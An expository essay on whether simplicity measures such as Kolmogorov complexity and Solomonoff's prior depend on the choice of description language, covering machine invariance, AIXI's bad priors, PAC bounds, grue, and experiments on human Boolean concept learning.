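*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that Kolmogorov's measure supplies the formal and universal notion of simplicity that Occam's razor lacks. One of its examples is a man who walks past houses numbered 1, 2 and 3. He expects the next to be 4, although the numbers also fit a street that uses only primes (counting 1 as prime), where the next would be 5. In most programming languages, counting upwards takes a shorter program than listing primes, so Solomonoff's prior also gives 4 a higher probability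 than 5.

Which of two programs is shorter can depend on the machine. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the example of a row of ten zeros. On what he calls a natural machine, "print zeros for ever" is shorter than "print ten zeros, then ones for ever", but on a "gruesome" machine it is longer.

Suppose "print zeros for ever" takes 20 bits on A, "print ten zeros followed by ones" takes 45, and we ignore all other programs. Then the odds that the eleventh bit is a zero are 2²⁵ to 1, or about 34 million to one. B, built as before, reserves the one-bit program 0 for ten zeros followed by ones. "Print zeros for ever" takes 21 bits on B, so the odds are about a million to one that the eleventh bit is a one. Both machines are universal, and both learners follow Solomonoff's method exactly.

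Choosing a universal machine is the same as choosing a prior. We can build a prior by computably assigning a positive weight to every hypothesis in a very broad class, which includes all the computable ones. According to a theorem discussed in Sterkenburg's dissertation, the priors we can build this way are exactly those we can get by varying the universal machine.

### How much data outweighs the constant

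The learner who uses B is badly wrong about the eleventh bit, but the zero that appears there rules out "ten zeros, then ones" for good. Someone could build a machine that favors many such sequences, each switching to ones at a different point, but the total error they can cause is limited.

The limit follows from an inequality that *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* calls the central ingredient of the convergence proof. If the true hypothesis takes K bits, Solomonoff's prior gives the data at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the true hypothesis gives them. If the true hypothesis specifies a single sequence, it gives the data probability 1, so the prior always gives them at least 2^(−K). The prior's probability for the data is the product of the probabilities the learner gave to each bit as it arrived. Each time she gives the correct bit a probability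 of one half or less, the product falls by at least half, so this can happen at most K times.

A learner on A therefore makes at most 20 errors on a sequence of zeros, however long it runs, and a learner on B makes at most 21. With a translation constant of 1,000 bits, the limit would be 1,020. A learner with only a few dozen observations could get every one wrong without reaching that limit, but for a learner with a million observations, 1,020 errors is only about 0.1% of them.

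Sterkenburg gives a more general version that covers probabilistic hypotheses. A common measure of a learner's loss on a prediction is −log₂ of the probability she gave to what happened, which is one bit if that probability was 1/2. If her prior gives some hypothesis a weight of 2^(−K), her total loss exceeds that hypothesis's by at most K bits on any data. Changing the machine raises this limit by at most the translation constant.

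How quickly the evidence uses up those bits depends on how different the rival hypotheses are. Suppose the machine gives a false hypothesis a head start over the true one. The number of observations needed to cancel it, on average, is the head start divided by the evidence that each observation provides:

| True hypothesis and its rival | Evidence per observation | To cancel 100 bits | To cancel 1,000 bits |
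|---|---|---|---|
| Two definite sequences, at a point where they differ | decisive | 1 | 1 |
| A coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and a fair coin | 0.53 bits | about 190 | about 1,900 |
| A coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and a fair coin | 0.029 bits | about 3,400 | about 34,000 |
| "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", before 2100 | 0 bits | no number is enough | no number is enough |

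The defenders are right about the first three rows. Any fixed constant is finite, so enough data will outweigh it if the hypotheses keep making different predictions. But this doesn't answer Goodman because, as the last row shows, whichever of his two hypotheses the machine favours at the start keeps its whole lead until 2100. Neth grants that different priors converge in the long run, but says this gives us no reason to predict a green emerald rather than a grue one after any finite number of green ones.

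Given enough data, any two machines will almost certainly make similar predictions, but how much is enough depends on the machines. However much data we have, we can choose two machines that still make opposite predictions about the next observation, because we can give one of them a short program for "everything seen so far, then a change".

Convergence is almost certain, but not guaranteed. Sterkenburg wrote in 2016 that Solomonoff's priors all eventually give the same predictions, but he corrected this in his dissertation. For every universal machine, there is another machine and an infinite sequence on which the two machines' predictions never converge. Such sequences have probability zero under the priors themselves, so this exception matters less in practice than the shortage of data.

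Convergence also doesn't show that shorter hypotheses deserve more belief. The proof requires only that the prior give the true hypothesis some positive weight, and a prior that favoured long programs over short ones for the first billion hypotheses could do that too. Sterkenburg concludes that Solomonoff's method is reliable because it includes so many hypotheses, and that it isn't clear what Occam's razor adds.

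### Agents that choose their own evidence

So far the learner's predictions have not affected the data it receives, but an agent's actions can determine what it sees. The best-known theoretical example of such an agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI uses a version of Solomonoff's prior to predict the results of its actions, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for some choices of universal machine, AIXI behaves very badly and may never recover.

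They call one of their constructions the dogmatic prior. It can be built around any policy that a computer could follow, such as always pressing the left-hand button. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The construction uses an environment that behaves according to the probabilities in AIXI's original prior as long as the agent keeps to the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure. The dogmatic prior puts a weight of ½ on this environment and ε/2 on the original prior, where ε is a small number. Every environment that had a positive weight in the original prior still has one, so the new prior is just as universal.

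With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that pressing the right-hand button would mean no reward ever again. Even if the expected reward for pressing it were 1, the maximum, under the original prior, the agent would expect less than 0.01. It therefore keeps pressing the left-hand button as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Its observations can't correct this belief, because the punishing environment and the original prior make identical predictions about an agent that never presses the right-hand button. Similarly, a taster who believes that hot, bright bowls are poisonous will never try the two bowls that could prove her wrong.

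The translation constant can be tiny here. Leike and Hutter calculate that programs for the original machine need about log₂(1/ε) extra bits on the bad one, or seven bits when ε = 0.01. Running the bad machine's programs on the original takes a longer interpreter, because it has to include the policy. In a prediction game, seven extra bits would allow seven extra errors, but they can lead AIXI to choose the wrong action for its whole lifetime.

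In one of their examples, the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, but its prior is dogmatic about a policy that gets only every third bit right, so it does worse than random guessing. They say this failure disappears if the agent looks only one step ahead, because the prospect of a distant punishment then can't deter it.

Their other construction, the indifference prior, applies to an agent that counts rewards from only its first m steps. Each program for the machine must begin with m extra bits, which the machine uses to scramble the agent's first m actions. Since every setting of these bits has equal weight, all actions have the same expected results, and the agent has no reason to choose one over another. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior", which stops a computable variant of AIXI from acting at all.

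Even with a bad prior, AIXI still learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, but it has no reason to find out what other actions would do. One remedy is to make it explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as though it were true. Leike and Hutter discuss another method, BayesExp, which eventually does well on average whatever the machine, but only by taking actions that the agent itself expects to be dangerous or to lose a lot of reward. They conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to a choice of machine. Their priors are deliberately bad, and they call the machines behind them unnatural, but excluding those machines requires a standard of naturalness that the invariance theorem doesn't provide.

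### Approximations that need not converge

No computer can compute Solomonoff's prior exactly. To find the shortest program for a string, we would have to run all the shorter ones, but some of them never stop, and no general procedure can identify which. Proponents reply that we can approximate the prior, for example by stopping the search after a fixed time and using the shortest program found by then. Solomonoff described his prior as a "gold standard" for practical methods to aim at.

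Neth's dilemma is that this reply undermines the earlier one about convergence. Two Solomonoff priors converge because they agree on which events have probability zero. Computable priors don't have to agree on this, as Neth shows using an argument the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963.

For any computable prior, a computer can generate an infinite sequence that has probability zero under that prior. At each step, it computes the prior's probability that the next bit is a 1, given the bits so far, and writes a 1 if that probability is below one half and a 0 otherwise. Each bit it writes therefore has a probability of at most one half, so the first n bits together have a probability of at most 2^(−n). If the prior treats every bit as a fair coin toss, the sequence is all zeros, and a learner with that prior will still give the next bit an even chance of being a 1, however many zeros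 she has seen.

So every computable prior rules out some pattern that a computer could produce, and a different computable prior may allow it. A learner who expected only zeros would correctly predict, from the start, the pattern that the coin-tosser rules out. When two priors differ in this way, the convergence theorem no longer applies. Neth cites a 2018 result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one prior gives positive probability to something the other rules out, it must also give positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence. If the two approximations came from a natural machine and a gruesome one, the difference between them might never disappear.

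A defender who insists on convergence therefore has a method that nobody can use. If she settles for approximations instead, she can't dismiss the choice of machine by saying that data will correct it.

Neth considers two replies that a defender of Solomonoff's method could make. The first is to accept only approximations that agree about what has probability zero. But these would all rule out some of the same computable patterns in advance, and Solomonoff's method was meant to avoid such assumptions. The second is to say that Solomonoff's prior represents the defender's beliefs, and that the approximations are only tools for reporting them. Neth doubts that a physical agent could have beliefs that no computer can represent.

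The dilemma concerns guarantees and doesn't show that practical learners will disagree. If two computable priors both give the true hypothesis positive weight, the limit on total loss holds for each, and the table above still shows roughly how much data they need. The guarantee fails if either prior gives the true hypothesis zero weight, and we can't rule that out just because the prior approximates Solomonoff's.

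Sterkenburg goes further and argues that calling a method an approximation of this kind is almost uninformative. For any computable prediction method, we can choose a universal machine and a time limit that make the method count as one. If someone says that a learner approximates Solomonoff's prior, as some researchers have said of neural networks, we still need to know which machine they mean before we can tell what the learner will treat as simple.

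## Whether any description language is the right one

If one hypothesis is objectively simpler than another, there must be a right universal machine or vocabulary for measuring their simplicity. Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose a machine non-arbitrarily. Several people have tried since, and others have looked for a defence of simplicity that works in any language.

### Small machines and stricter requirements

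The smallest universal machine is an obvious candidate for defining the right description language. A machine rigged to output a particular string needs extra parts to store that string, so preferring small machines disfavours rigged ones.

Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen review the concrete machines proposed so far in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025). Leonid Levin described one in 1977 and expected it to agree with other natural choices to within a few hundred bits. Chaitin based one on a version of the programming language LISP. John Tromp reduced a universal machine to 425 bits using combinatory logic, a minimal notation in which programs consist of functions applied to one another.

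But Tromp's figure of 425 bits is measured in combinatory logic. Someone who describes machines in another notation will get different sizes, and may find that a different machine is smallest. A small machine can also have large translation constants. Bauwens and colleagues roughly estimate these constants at 10,000 to 100,000 bits, based on 8-bit home computers, where an interpreter for a language like Pascal could fit into a few kilobytes.

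We can make particular constants small, but only by adding primitives. Suppose we want some operation, such as swapping the two halves of a pair, to add almost nothing to a description. Start with a machine U and define U′ like this:

- if the program starts with 1, run the rest on U;
- if the program starts with 0, run the rest on U′, then apply the operation.

On U′ the operation takes one bit, and no description gets more than one bit longer. The taster made the same kind of change when she added "crisp" to her vocabulary. Bauwens and colleagues show that one machine can make this change for a hundred operations at once, at about ten bits each, but someone still has to choose the operations.

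Levin wanted to reduce the arbitrariness in the choice of description language to a few bits, because complexity often appears as an exponent. In Solomonoff's prior, for example, a difference of 30 bits changes the odds by a factor of about a billion. Levin thought this reduction would take a very explicit idea of what "natural" means.

Another approach is to require more of a machine than universality, because universality alone rules out very little. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* points out that a universal machine could produce a row of zeros so rarely that the row would count as more complex than any other string. Kolmogorov required only that a machine be optimal, meaning that no other machine gives complexities that are lower by more than a fixed amount. Solomonoff also required it to run any other machine's programs unchanged after a suitable prefix.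 His requirement is stricter because a machine that accepts only programs with an even number of bits can meet Kolmogorov's but not Solomonoff's.

Bauwens and colleagues prove that for every optimal machine, some machine that meets Solomonoff's stricter requirement gives every string exactly the same complexity. So although the requirement excludes some machines, it excludes none of the simplicity orderings that optimal machines produce. The proof uses the fact that a program beginning with a long enough row of zeros is never the shortest one for its output, because stating the length of the row takes fewer bits than writing it out. These programs can therefore be reassigned to run every other machine without changing the length of any shortest program.

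### Averaging over machines

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to avoid choosing one universal machine by giving each one a weight. He reasoned that unnatural machines are hard to emulate. For example, a rigged machine might reserve the program 0 for printing a record of a million coin tosses. It could run an ordinary machine's programs by adding a one-bit prefix, but the ordinary machine would need about a million extra bits to run the rigged machine's programs.

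Müller turned this into a random walk among universal machines. After a machine reads one random bit, the way it handles the rest of its input defines a machine, possibly a different one. The walk moves to that machine, which reads another random bit, and it visits only machines that are still universal. If the walk settled into spending a fixed share of its time at each machine, those shares would be natural weights, and rigged machines would get very small ones.

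The walk doesn't settle. Müller constructs an endless sequence of universal machines, each of which leads to the next with a probability that rapidly approaches one, so a walk that enters the sequence may never leave it. Each machine mostly emulates slightly modified copies of itself, and Müller compares the sequence to a computer virus. The walk does settle when it is restricted to certain collections of machines, but someone has to choose the collection.

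That choice can't be unique either. If we take a collection that works and relabel every machine's output by the same computable, reversible rule, such as swapping zeros and ones, the relabelled machines emulate one another exactly as the originals did. They therefore also form a collection that works, but the probability of each string has moved to its new label. In Müller's example, one physicist encodes the state of a box of gas by listing the particles' positions and then their velocities, and another lists the velocities first. Nothing about the gas makes either encoding the right one, yet the complexity of the state can differ between them. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine must fail.

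Kelly (2005) makes a similar point in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* about the instruments that feed data to a learner. If an instrument records green as 0 and blue as 1, a learner who prefers constant sequences will expect the next emeralds to be green after seeing green ones. If the instrument records grue as 0 and bleen as 1 instead, the same learner will expect the next emeralds to be grue.

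Müller's argument rules out any criterion based only on how machines run one another's programs, because relabelling leaves that unchanged. The argument doesn't apply to a criterion that depends on something outside the machines, such as the world that the strings describe.

### Languages shaped by their surroundings

In his 1969 essay *Natural Kinds*, Quine argued that people are born with a sense of which things are similar, since without one they could never learn anything from examples. He also argued that natural selection has shaped this sense to fit the world, because creatures that make bad predictions tend to die before they reproduce.

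Quine knew he was using biology, which rests on induction, to explain why induction works. He didn't regard this as a vicious circle, because he saw philosophy as part of science and was not trying to justify science from outside. He also accepted that our sense of similarity has limits. Colour helps people find food, but physicists have little use for it in classifying things.

However, natural selection can't explain why we project "green" rather than "grue", because all our ancestors lived before 2100, and until then both words predict equally well. If selection made any difference, it probably did so because an eye whose response depends on the date is harder to grow than one whose response doesn't. That is a fact about how creatures develop, and it gives no information about emeralds after 2100.

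Languages change much faster than genes, and they may also come to fit their surroundings. Barrett and LaCroix (2020) discuss the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to every possibility that a language distinguishes. They claim that if a language evolved because it helped its speakers act successfully, we should expect it to reflect how probable things are in the world where it evolved. They don't claim that evolution justifies the principle.

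The philosopher Jon Williamson goes further and argues that language dependence is often desirable. Speakers with dozens of words for snow probably live somewhere snowy, so their vocabulary contains background knowledge that their beliefs ought to reflect.

In a version of an example Williamson discusses, each of two particles may or may not have a property Q. In a language without names for the particles, there are three possibilities: neither has Q, one does, or both do. Indifference treats these as equally probable, so the probability that at least one particle has Q is 2/3. If the language names the particles a and b, "only a has Q" and "only b has Q" become separate possibilities, which makes four in total, and the probability is 3/4. Williamson answers that the language without names suits bosons, such as photons, because they are indistinguishable, while the language with names suits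 the distinguishable particles of classical physics.

The example also shows how an inherited language can be wrong. Physicists were used to counting particles as though each had a name. In 1924 Satyendra Nath Bose derived the known law of thermal radiation by counting light quanta without names, and the reason to accept his method was its agreement with experiment. A vocabulary may well carry information about the settings where people have used it, but they need other evidence to know whether that information applies to a new problem. Williamson acknowledges that most of the work of turning what a language implies into explicit constraints on belief remains to be done.

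### What a learner can reach

Ebtekar and colleagues, building on work by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, propose replacing simplicity with accessibility. A method is accessible if the learner could plausibly use it, either because it is simple ("always predict 1") or because it is already established, like a software package that anyone can install. A program that contains next year's sports results might predict them perfectly, but nobody can obtain it this year, so a learner has no reason to regret not using it.

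They make this precise with what they call an information vantage point. It consists of a universal machine together with q, a store of everything the learner can look up. The learner uses Solomonoff's prior, but programs can now consult q, so anything in the store costs only the length of a pointer to it. Their main theorem compares this learner with any rival program p on any data x:

(learner's loss) − (rival's loss) ≤ I(p : x) + a constant.

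Loss is measured in bits, as before, and I(p : x) is the number of bits by which having p would shorten the description of x for someone who already has q. Suppose a rival loses 500 bits fewer than the learner over a season of football matches. Ignoring the constant, the rival's code must then contain at least 500 bits of information about those results that the learner couldn't look up. The theorem holds for data from any source. It guarantees that no realistic alternative would have predicted much better, but not that the learner's predictions are accurate.

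Ebtekar and colleagues say that this resolves which description language to use, because q can contain all the known ones. This does reduce the problem. If q indexes a thousand languages evenly, ten bits are enough to pick out any of them, so a hypothesis needs only about ten bits more than it would in the language that suits it best, instead of the thousands an interpreter might take.

But ten bits still change the odds by a factor of about a thousand, and the index doesn't have to make every language equally easy to find. Ebtekar and colleagues themselves mention the Library of Babel, from Jorge Luis Borges's story, which contains every possible book of 410 pages. Unless someone has put *Hamlet* somewhere easy to find, such as on an altar, the library is useless for finding it, because the directions to the book would be as complex as its text. A store of every possible language would be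 useless for the same reason. The usefulness of q depends on which languages it contains and how easy each is to find, but the theorem takes both as given, so a grue speaker whose store puts "grue" first gets the same guarantee as an English speaker.

The theorem's learner also has unlimited time to compute. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that with infinite computation "perhaps even Plato" could have discovered the transformer, the design behind modern language models. In practice, it was far out of his reach. They leave a version of the theorem with time limits to future work.

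### A guarantee for any code fixed in advance

Statistical learning theory has a result about short rules that doesn't require a special language. In the basic setting, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, a learner draws m examples independently from a fixed source and sees the correct label for each. The goal is to find a rule that is rarely wrong about further examples from the same source. The framework is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning because it allows the rule an error rate of up to ε and the procedure a small probability δ of failing.

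Suppose she fixes a prefix code for rules before she sees any data. Call a rule bad if its error rate is above ε.

1. A bad rule fits all m examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm).
2. Give each rule of length L a share δ × 2^(−L) of the permitted risk. In a prefix code, these shares add up to no more than δ.
3. A bad rule stays within its share if e^(−εm) ≤ δ × 2^(−L). Taking logarithms gives

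m ≥ (1/ε)(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, no bad rule short enough to satisfy this inequality will fit all the examples. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a 20-bit rule needs about 170 examples and a 200-bit rule about 1,420.

The guarantee holds for any prefix code. If the same rule takes 20 bits in one code and 200 in another, a learner who chose the second code needs more examples to get the same guarantee for that rule. But she must choose the code before seeing the data, because anyone can design a code afterwards that describes a chosen rule in one bit.

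The bound doesn't help us choose between "green" and "grue." It applies only to new examples from the same source, and when that source is emeralds examined before 2100, the two words apply to exactly the same emeralds.

In computer science, an Occam algorithm is a learner that reliably finds a fairly short rule to fit its data. Some computer scientists have presented results like this one as a justification of Occam's razor. Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, objects that a very similar theorem would justify a preference for complex hypotheses. The proof depends on the number of candidates, and their length matters only because there are few short ones. Suppose the learner lists 2²⁰ rules in advance, about a million, each ten thousand bits long. If one of them fits 170 examples, she gets the same guarantee as for a 20-bit rule. Herrmann describes an "Anti-Occam" algorithm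 that considers only the most complex hypotheses. Shalizi, in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, makes the same point by numbering all the rules and keeping only those with prime numbers.

A list of long rules is useful only if one of them fits. Herrmann argues that Occam algorithms have this problem too. The learner doesn't know the true rule, so she can't know that it is short. She must be assuming that some short rule is similar enough to it to fit the sample.

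Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) reply in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* that this misreads the definition. If the true rule has length ℓ, an Occam algorithm may return a rule of up to ℓ^c × m^α bits, where c is at least 1 and α is at least 0 but less than 1. That limit is never below ℓ, so the true rule is always among the candidates. They also argue that the Anti-Occam algorithm isn't well defined, because descriptions can be arbitrarily long, so there need be no most complex hypothesis. But descriptions do have a minimum length, so a learner who knows nothing about the true rule can start with the shortest ones and raise the limit until the true rule is included.

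They nevertheless agree with Herrmann that none of this makes simple hypotheses more likely to be true. They quote the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who wrote in 1978 that no logical argument can "possibly connect simplicity with credibility". In their view, starting with short descriptions is a practical way to organise a search, and any other scale with a lowest value would work in principle.

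Their reply succeeds against the Anti-Occam algorithm, but it gives no reason to prefer one language over another. The learner can raise the limit in whatever code she likes, and Herrmann's long rules become short in a code that gives each one a 20-bit serial number. The code determines how soon she reaches the true rule, and so how many examples she needs. Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept this and say that how learnable something is may depend on how we represent it.

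In a 2024 paper on the same theory, Sterkenburg defends a qualified version of the razor. A smaller set of candidates comes with a better guarantee, but the guarantee covers only how the learner's choice compares with the other candidates. The learner therefore has to use what she already knows about the problem to limit how far she simplifies.

### Fewer changes of mind

Kelly also rejects the usual defences of Ockham's razor. He argues that a method that always points to the simplest theory can't indicate which theory is true, just as a thermometer stuck at one reading can't indicate the temperature. He also rejects the defence from long-run convergence, because it shows only that a learner can recover if the razor misleads her. He argues instead that the razor minimises how often a learner has to change her mind before settling on the truth.

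Suppose a machine releases marbles at unpredictable times, and we want to know how many it will release in all. After two marbles, a follower of Ockham's razor answers "two". If a third appears, she changes her answer once. A bolder observer answers "three" after seeing two. If no more marbles come, she must eventually switch to "two", or she would be wrong forever if there are only two. A third marble could then appear, and she would have to change her answer again.

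In this example, simplicity depends on the order in which the data can refute the possible answers, rather than on the length of their descriptions. Kelly says that his argument supports Ockham's razor for choosing between models with different numbers of parameters, but not for inferring arbitrary computable functions. His argument therefore doesn't support program length as a general measure of simplicity.

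Goodman's problem also applies to this argument, because the hypothesis it favours depends on the question we ask. If we ask whether all emeralds are green or all are grue, either answer may have to be reversed once, in 2100. If we ask how many times the colour of newly examined emeralds will change, "green" has the advantage, because it means no changes and "grue" means one. But a grue speaker would ask how many times they will change from grue to bleen, which would give "grue" the advantage.

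### Weak rules instead of short ones

Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, proposes that a learner should choose the weakest rule that gives the right answers, rather than the shortest. The weakest rule is the one that excludes the fewest possibilities. In his formal system, a vocabulary is a set of basic facts, and a statement is a set of those facts that can all be true together. A statement's length is the number of facts in it, and its weakness is the number of statements that contain it, including itself.

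Bennett reports that in earlier experiments, choosing weak rules over short ones improved the rate of generalisation by 110 to 500%. He had also proved that choosing the weakest rule gives the best chance of generalising if all tasks are equally likely. If the vocabulary contains every possible fact, a single basic fact can express any rule, so all rules are equally short, the same device as Lewis's predicate F. Real vocabularies are finite, because a bounded physical system can hold only a finite amount of information. Bennett argues that a process such as natural selection, which favours versatility, will tend to give weak rules short expressions. Short rules would then generalise well only because they tend to be weak.

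This is a plausible explanation of why brevity often works, but weakness also depends on the vocabulary. Suppose the only basic facts are "it is a bird" and "it is a fish", which can't both hold. Each statement is contained only in itself, so each has a weakness of 1. If we add "it is a robin" and "it is a wren", then "it is a bird" is contained in three statements: itself, "bird and robin", and "bird and wren". Its weakness is now 3, while that of "it is a fish" is still 1. If we then add three kinds of fish, the weakness of "it is a fish" rises to 4 and overtakes that of "it is a bird", though only the vocabulary has changed.

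The proof assumes that all tasks the vocabulary can express are equally likely, so this assumption also depends on the vocabulary. Bennett could reply that a creature's body and senses fix its vocabulary. Weakness would then be well defined for each creature, but different creatures could still disagree about which rule is weakest.

### Arguments for a machine as arguments for a bias

In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg considers how one could justify choosing a particular universal machine. The theory behind Solomonoff's method supports all universal machines equally, because all are reliable in the long run. An argument for one machine must therefore rest on something else, and he thinks such arguments "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases". He suggests that researchers stop trying to approximate a universal method and think hard about which bias their own method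 has or should have.

One way to test an argument for a description language is to ask whether it would still give a learner any reason to use that language if her data came from a very different world. Quine's and Williamson's arguments clearly wouldn't, because they both recommend a language on the grounds that it suits certain surroundings, which is also how one would argue for a bias.

Tromp's machine is small whatever the data are like, but its size alone gives no reason to expect good predictions, so it is not a counterexample. To justify expecting them, a defender would also have to assume that the processes behind the data tend to have short programs in combinatory logic, which is a claim about the data. Müller's weights would have needed a similar assumption even if his random walk had settled.

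Accessibility is the hardest case for Sterkenburg, because the theorem holds for any data and still gives the learner a reason to use the information she has. But it doesn't favour one store of information over another, so learners with different stores get reasons to rely on the different biases those stores give them. The PAC bound similarly gives a reason to fix some code in advance, but not any particular one.

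Sterkenburg's verdict therefore holds for every proposal here that picks out a particular language and gives a reason to expect it to predict well. Some languages may still be better than others for a given task. Experiments on radiation, for example, gave physicists good evidence for counting photons without names.

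## Which hypotheses people find simple

Experiments can provide evidence about which description language people use, a question that argument can't settle. Psychologists teach people various categories and record which ones they find hard to learn. They then describe each category in several candidate languages and check which language gives the hard categories the longest descriptions. This method assumes that people learn a category more easily when its description is shorter in the description language they use.

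*The Logical Primitives of Thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of two categories, "red or square, or both" and "red or square, but not both". If the primitives are "and", "or" and "not", the second needs a longer description, such as "red and not square, or not red and square". If exclusive-or, which means "one or the other but not both", is also a primitive, the two descriptions are equally long. As with green and grue, neither category is simpler in itself. But if people find the second one harder, that is evidence that exclusive-or is not among their primitives, or at least that it is harder for them to use than "or".

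### Six ways to sort eight objects

The best-known data come from experiments that the psychologists Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published in 1961. Their objects differed in three features with two values each, such as size, shape and colour, which gives eight possible objects. People had to learn a category containing four of them. There are 70 ways to choose four objects from eight, but many of these become the same if we swap one feature with another or swap the two values of a feature. Grouping those together leaves six types.

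The taster's bowls have the same structure. The table gives one rule of each type, using H for hot, B for bright, R for reeking and "xor" for exclusive-or.

| Type | A bowl is tasty if | With "and", "or" and "not" | With xor as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | it is hot | H | H |
| II | it is hot or bright, but not both | (H and not B) or (not H and B) | H xor B |
| III | it reeks and is bright, or doesn't reek and is hot | (R and B) or (not R and H) | no shorter |
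| IV | it has at least two of the three features | (H and B) or (R and (H or B)) | no shorter |
| V | it is hot, except that a bright, reeking bowl must be cold | (H and not (B and R)) or (not H and B and R) | H xor (B and R) |
| VI | it has an odd number of the three features | (H and ((B and R) or (not B and not R))) or (not H and ((B and not R) or (not B and R))) | H xor B xor R |

The rule for type VI is parity, which answers yes when an odd number of the inputs are on.

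In *The acquisition of Boolean concepts*, Goodwin and Johnson-Laird describe how the 1961 experiments varied. In one study, people saw the objects one at a time, guessed whether each belonged and gradually learned the category. In two others, they saw all eight objects already sorted, and had to remember the category and state a rule for it. Some objects were geometric shapes and others were everyday things. The order of difficulty hardly changed across these variations. Type I was easiest, followed by type II, then types III, IV and V at about the same level, and type VI was hardest.

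The psychologist Jacob Feldman proposed an explanation in 2000. Feldman, in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, measured each category by its Boolean complexity, which is the number of feature mentions in its shortest logical formula. "Hot and not bright" has a complexity of 2, because connectives are free. The measure depends on which connectives the language allows:

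| | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest formula with "and", "or", "not" | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Shortest formula with xor as well | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Feldman's published values | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Usual human order, easiest first | 1st | 2nd | 3rd to 5th | 3rd to 5th | 3rd to 5th | 6th |

We can check several of the figures in the first row by hand. If a formula uses only "and", "or" and "not", and mentions heat once, then heating a bowl can change the answer in only one direction, either from no to yes or from yes to no. Under the type II rule, heating a dull bowl makes it tasty and heating a bright one spoils it, so the formula must mention heat twice. It must mention brightness twice for the same reason, for a total of four mentions. In type III, only smell can change the answer in both directions, so the minimum is two mentions of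 smell and one each of heat and brightness. Type V needs six mentions. Its rule amounts to "hot or reeking, but not both" among bright bowls and "hot or bright, but not both" among reeking bowls, so all three features can change the answer in both directions and each must appear twice. This argument gives minimums that are too low for types IV and VI, but the formulas in the table match the five and ten mentions that Goodwin and Johnson-Laird list.

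Adding exclusive-or to the language reduces parity from ten mentions to three, which takes it from by far the most complex type to simpler than types III and IV. But people find parity ("an odd number of the three") harder than type IV ("at least two of the three"), which matches the order of complexity in the language without exclusive-or.

### Feldman's test and its corrections

Feldman tested his idea with 215 people on 41 types of category, which were all the types with three or four features and two to four members. The objects were drawings of amoebas that differed in the shape, size, shading and number of their nuclei. Participants saw every object on one screen, sorted into members and non-members. The screen stayed up for five seconds per object in the smaller group. Participants then classified all the objects from memory. Most categories appeared in two versions, one with the smaller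 group as the members and the other with the larger group.

People did worse as Boolean complexity increased, and better when the members were the smaller group. Together these two factors explained about half the variation in performance. Feldman went too far in concluding that the difficulty of a category reflects its "intrinsic mathematical complexity" and not a peculiarly human bias, because the complexity he measured depends on choosing "and", "or" and "not" as the basic operations. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird also point out that which group was called the members accounted for almost 20% of the variation by itself.

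His formulas weren't all the shortest possible, either. Finding the shortest formula is computationally very hard in general, so he used approximate methods, which gave six mentions each for types III and IV instead of four and five respectively. *A note on the complexity of Boolean concepts* found shorter formulas for some of the six types, partly by using a standard minimisation technique from Boolean algebra, and showed that the new values no longer predict the human order. With the corrected values, type II ties with type III, although people in the 1961 experiments found type II easier. Types III, IV and V are no longer equal, although people find them nearly equally difficult. In a 1994 replication cited in *Linear Separability, Irrelevant Variability, and Categorization Difficulty* (Rosedahl and Ashby, 2022), the error rates for these three types were 6.1%, 6.5% and 7.5%.

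Feldman's longer formulas may fit people better because they are closer to how people think about these categories. He wrote types III, IV and V in the same form, as a rule with an exception. In the bowl versions above, each includes three of the four hot bowls, plus the one cold bowl that is bright and reeking. They differ only in which hot bowl they leave out. Someone who remembers "the hot ones, with one swap" would find all three about equally hard, even though two of them have shorter descriptions.

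People's descriptions of their categories support this caution. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird report an experiment in which participants worked out how the positions of three switches controlled a light, and then described the rule. Only 2% of the descriptions were the shortest possible using "and", "or" and "not". Many used other notions, such as two switches being "in the same position" or the number of switches pointing right. Every theory that Goodwin and Johnson-Laird review predicts that one of the categories is difficult, but people found it easy because they noticed that the light came on when the switches were "all on or all off". That rule takes six feature mentions in Feldman's language, but is much shorter in a language that has "all" as a primitive.

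### From remembering to inferring

Feldman's participants saw the whole category before he tested them, so his results concern how easily people remember a rule. They don't show which rule people would choose if the evidence fitted several. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, built a model that makes predictions about both. (The first author is the cognitive scientist Noah Goodman, not the philosopher who invented grue.)

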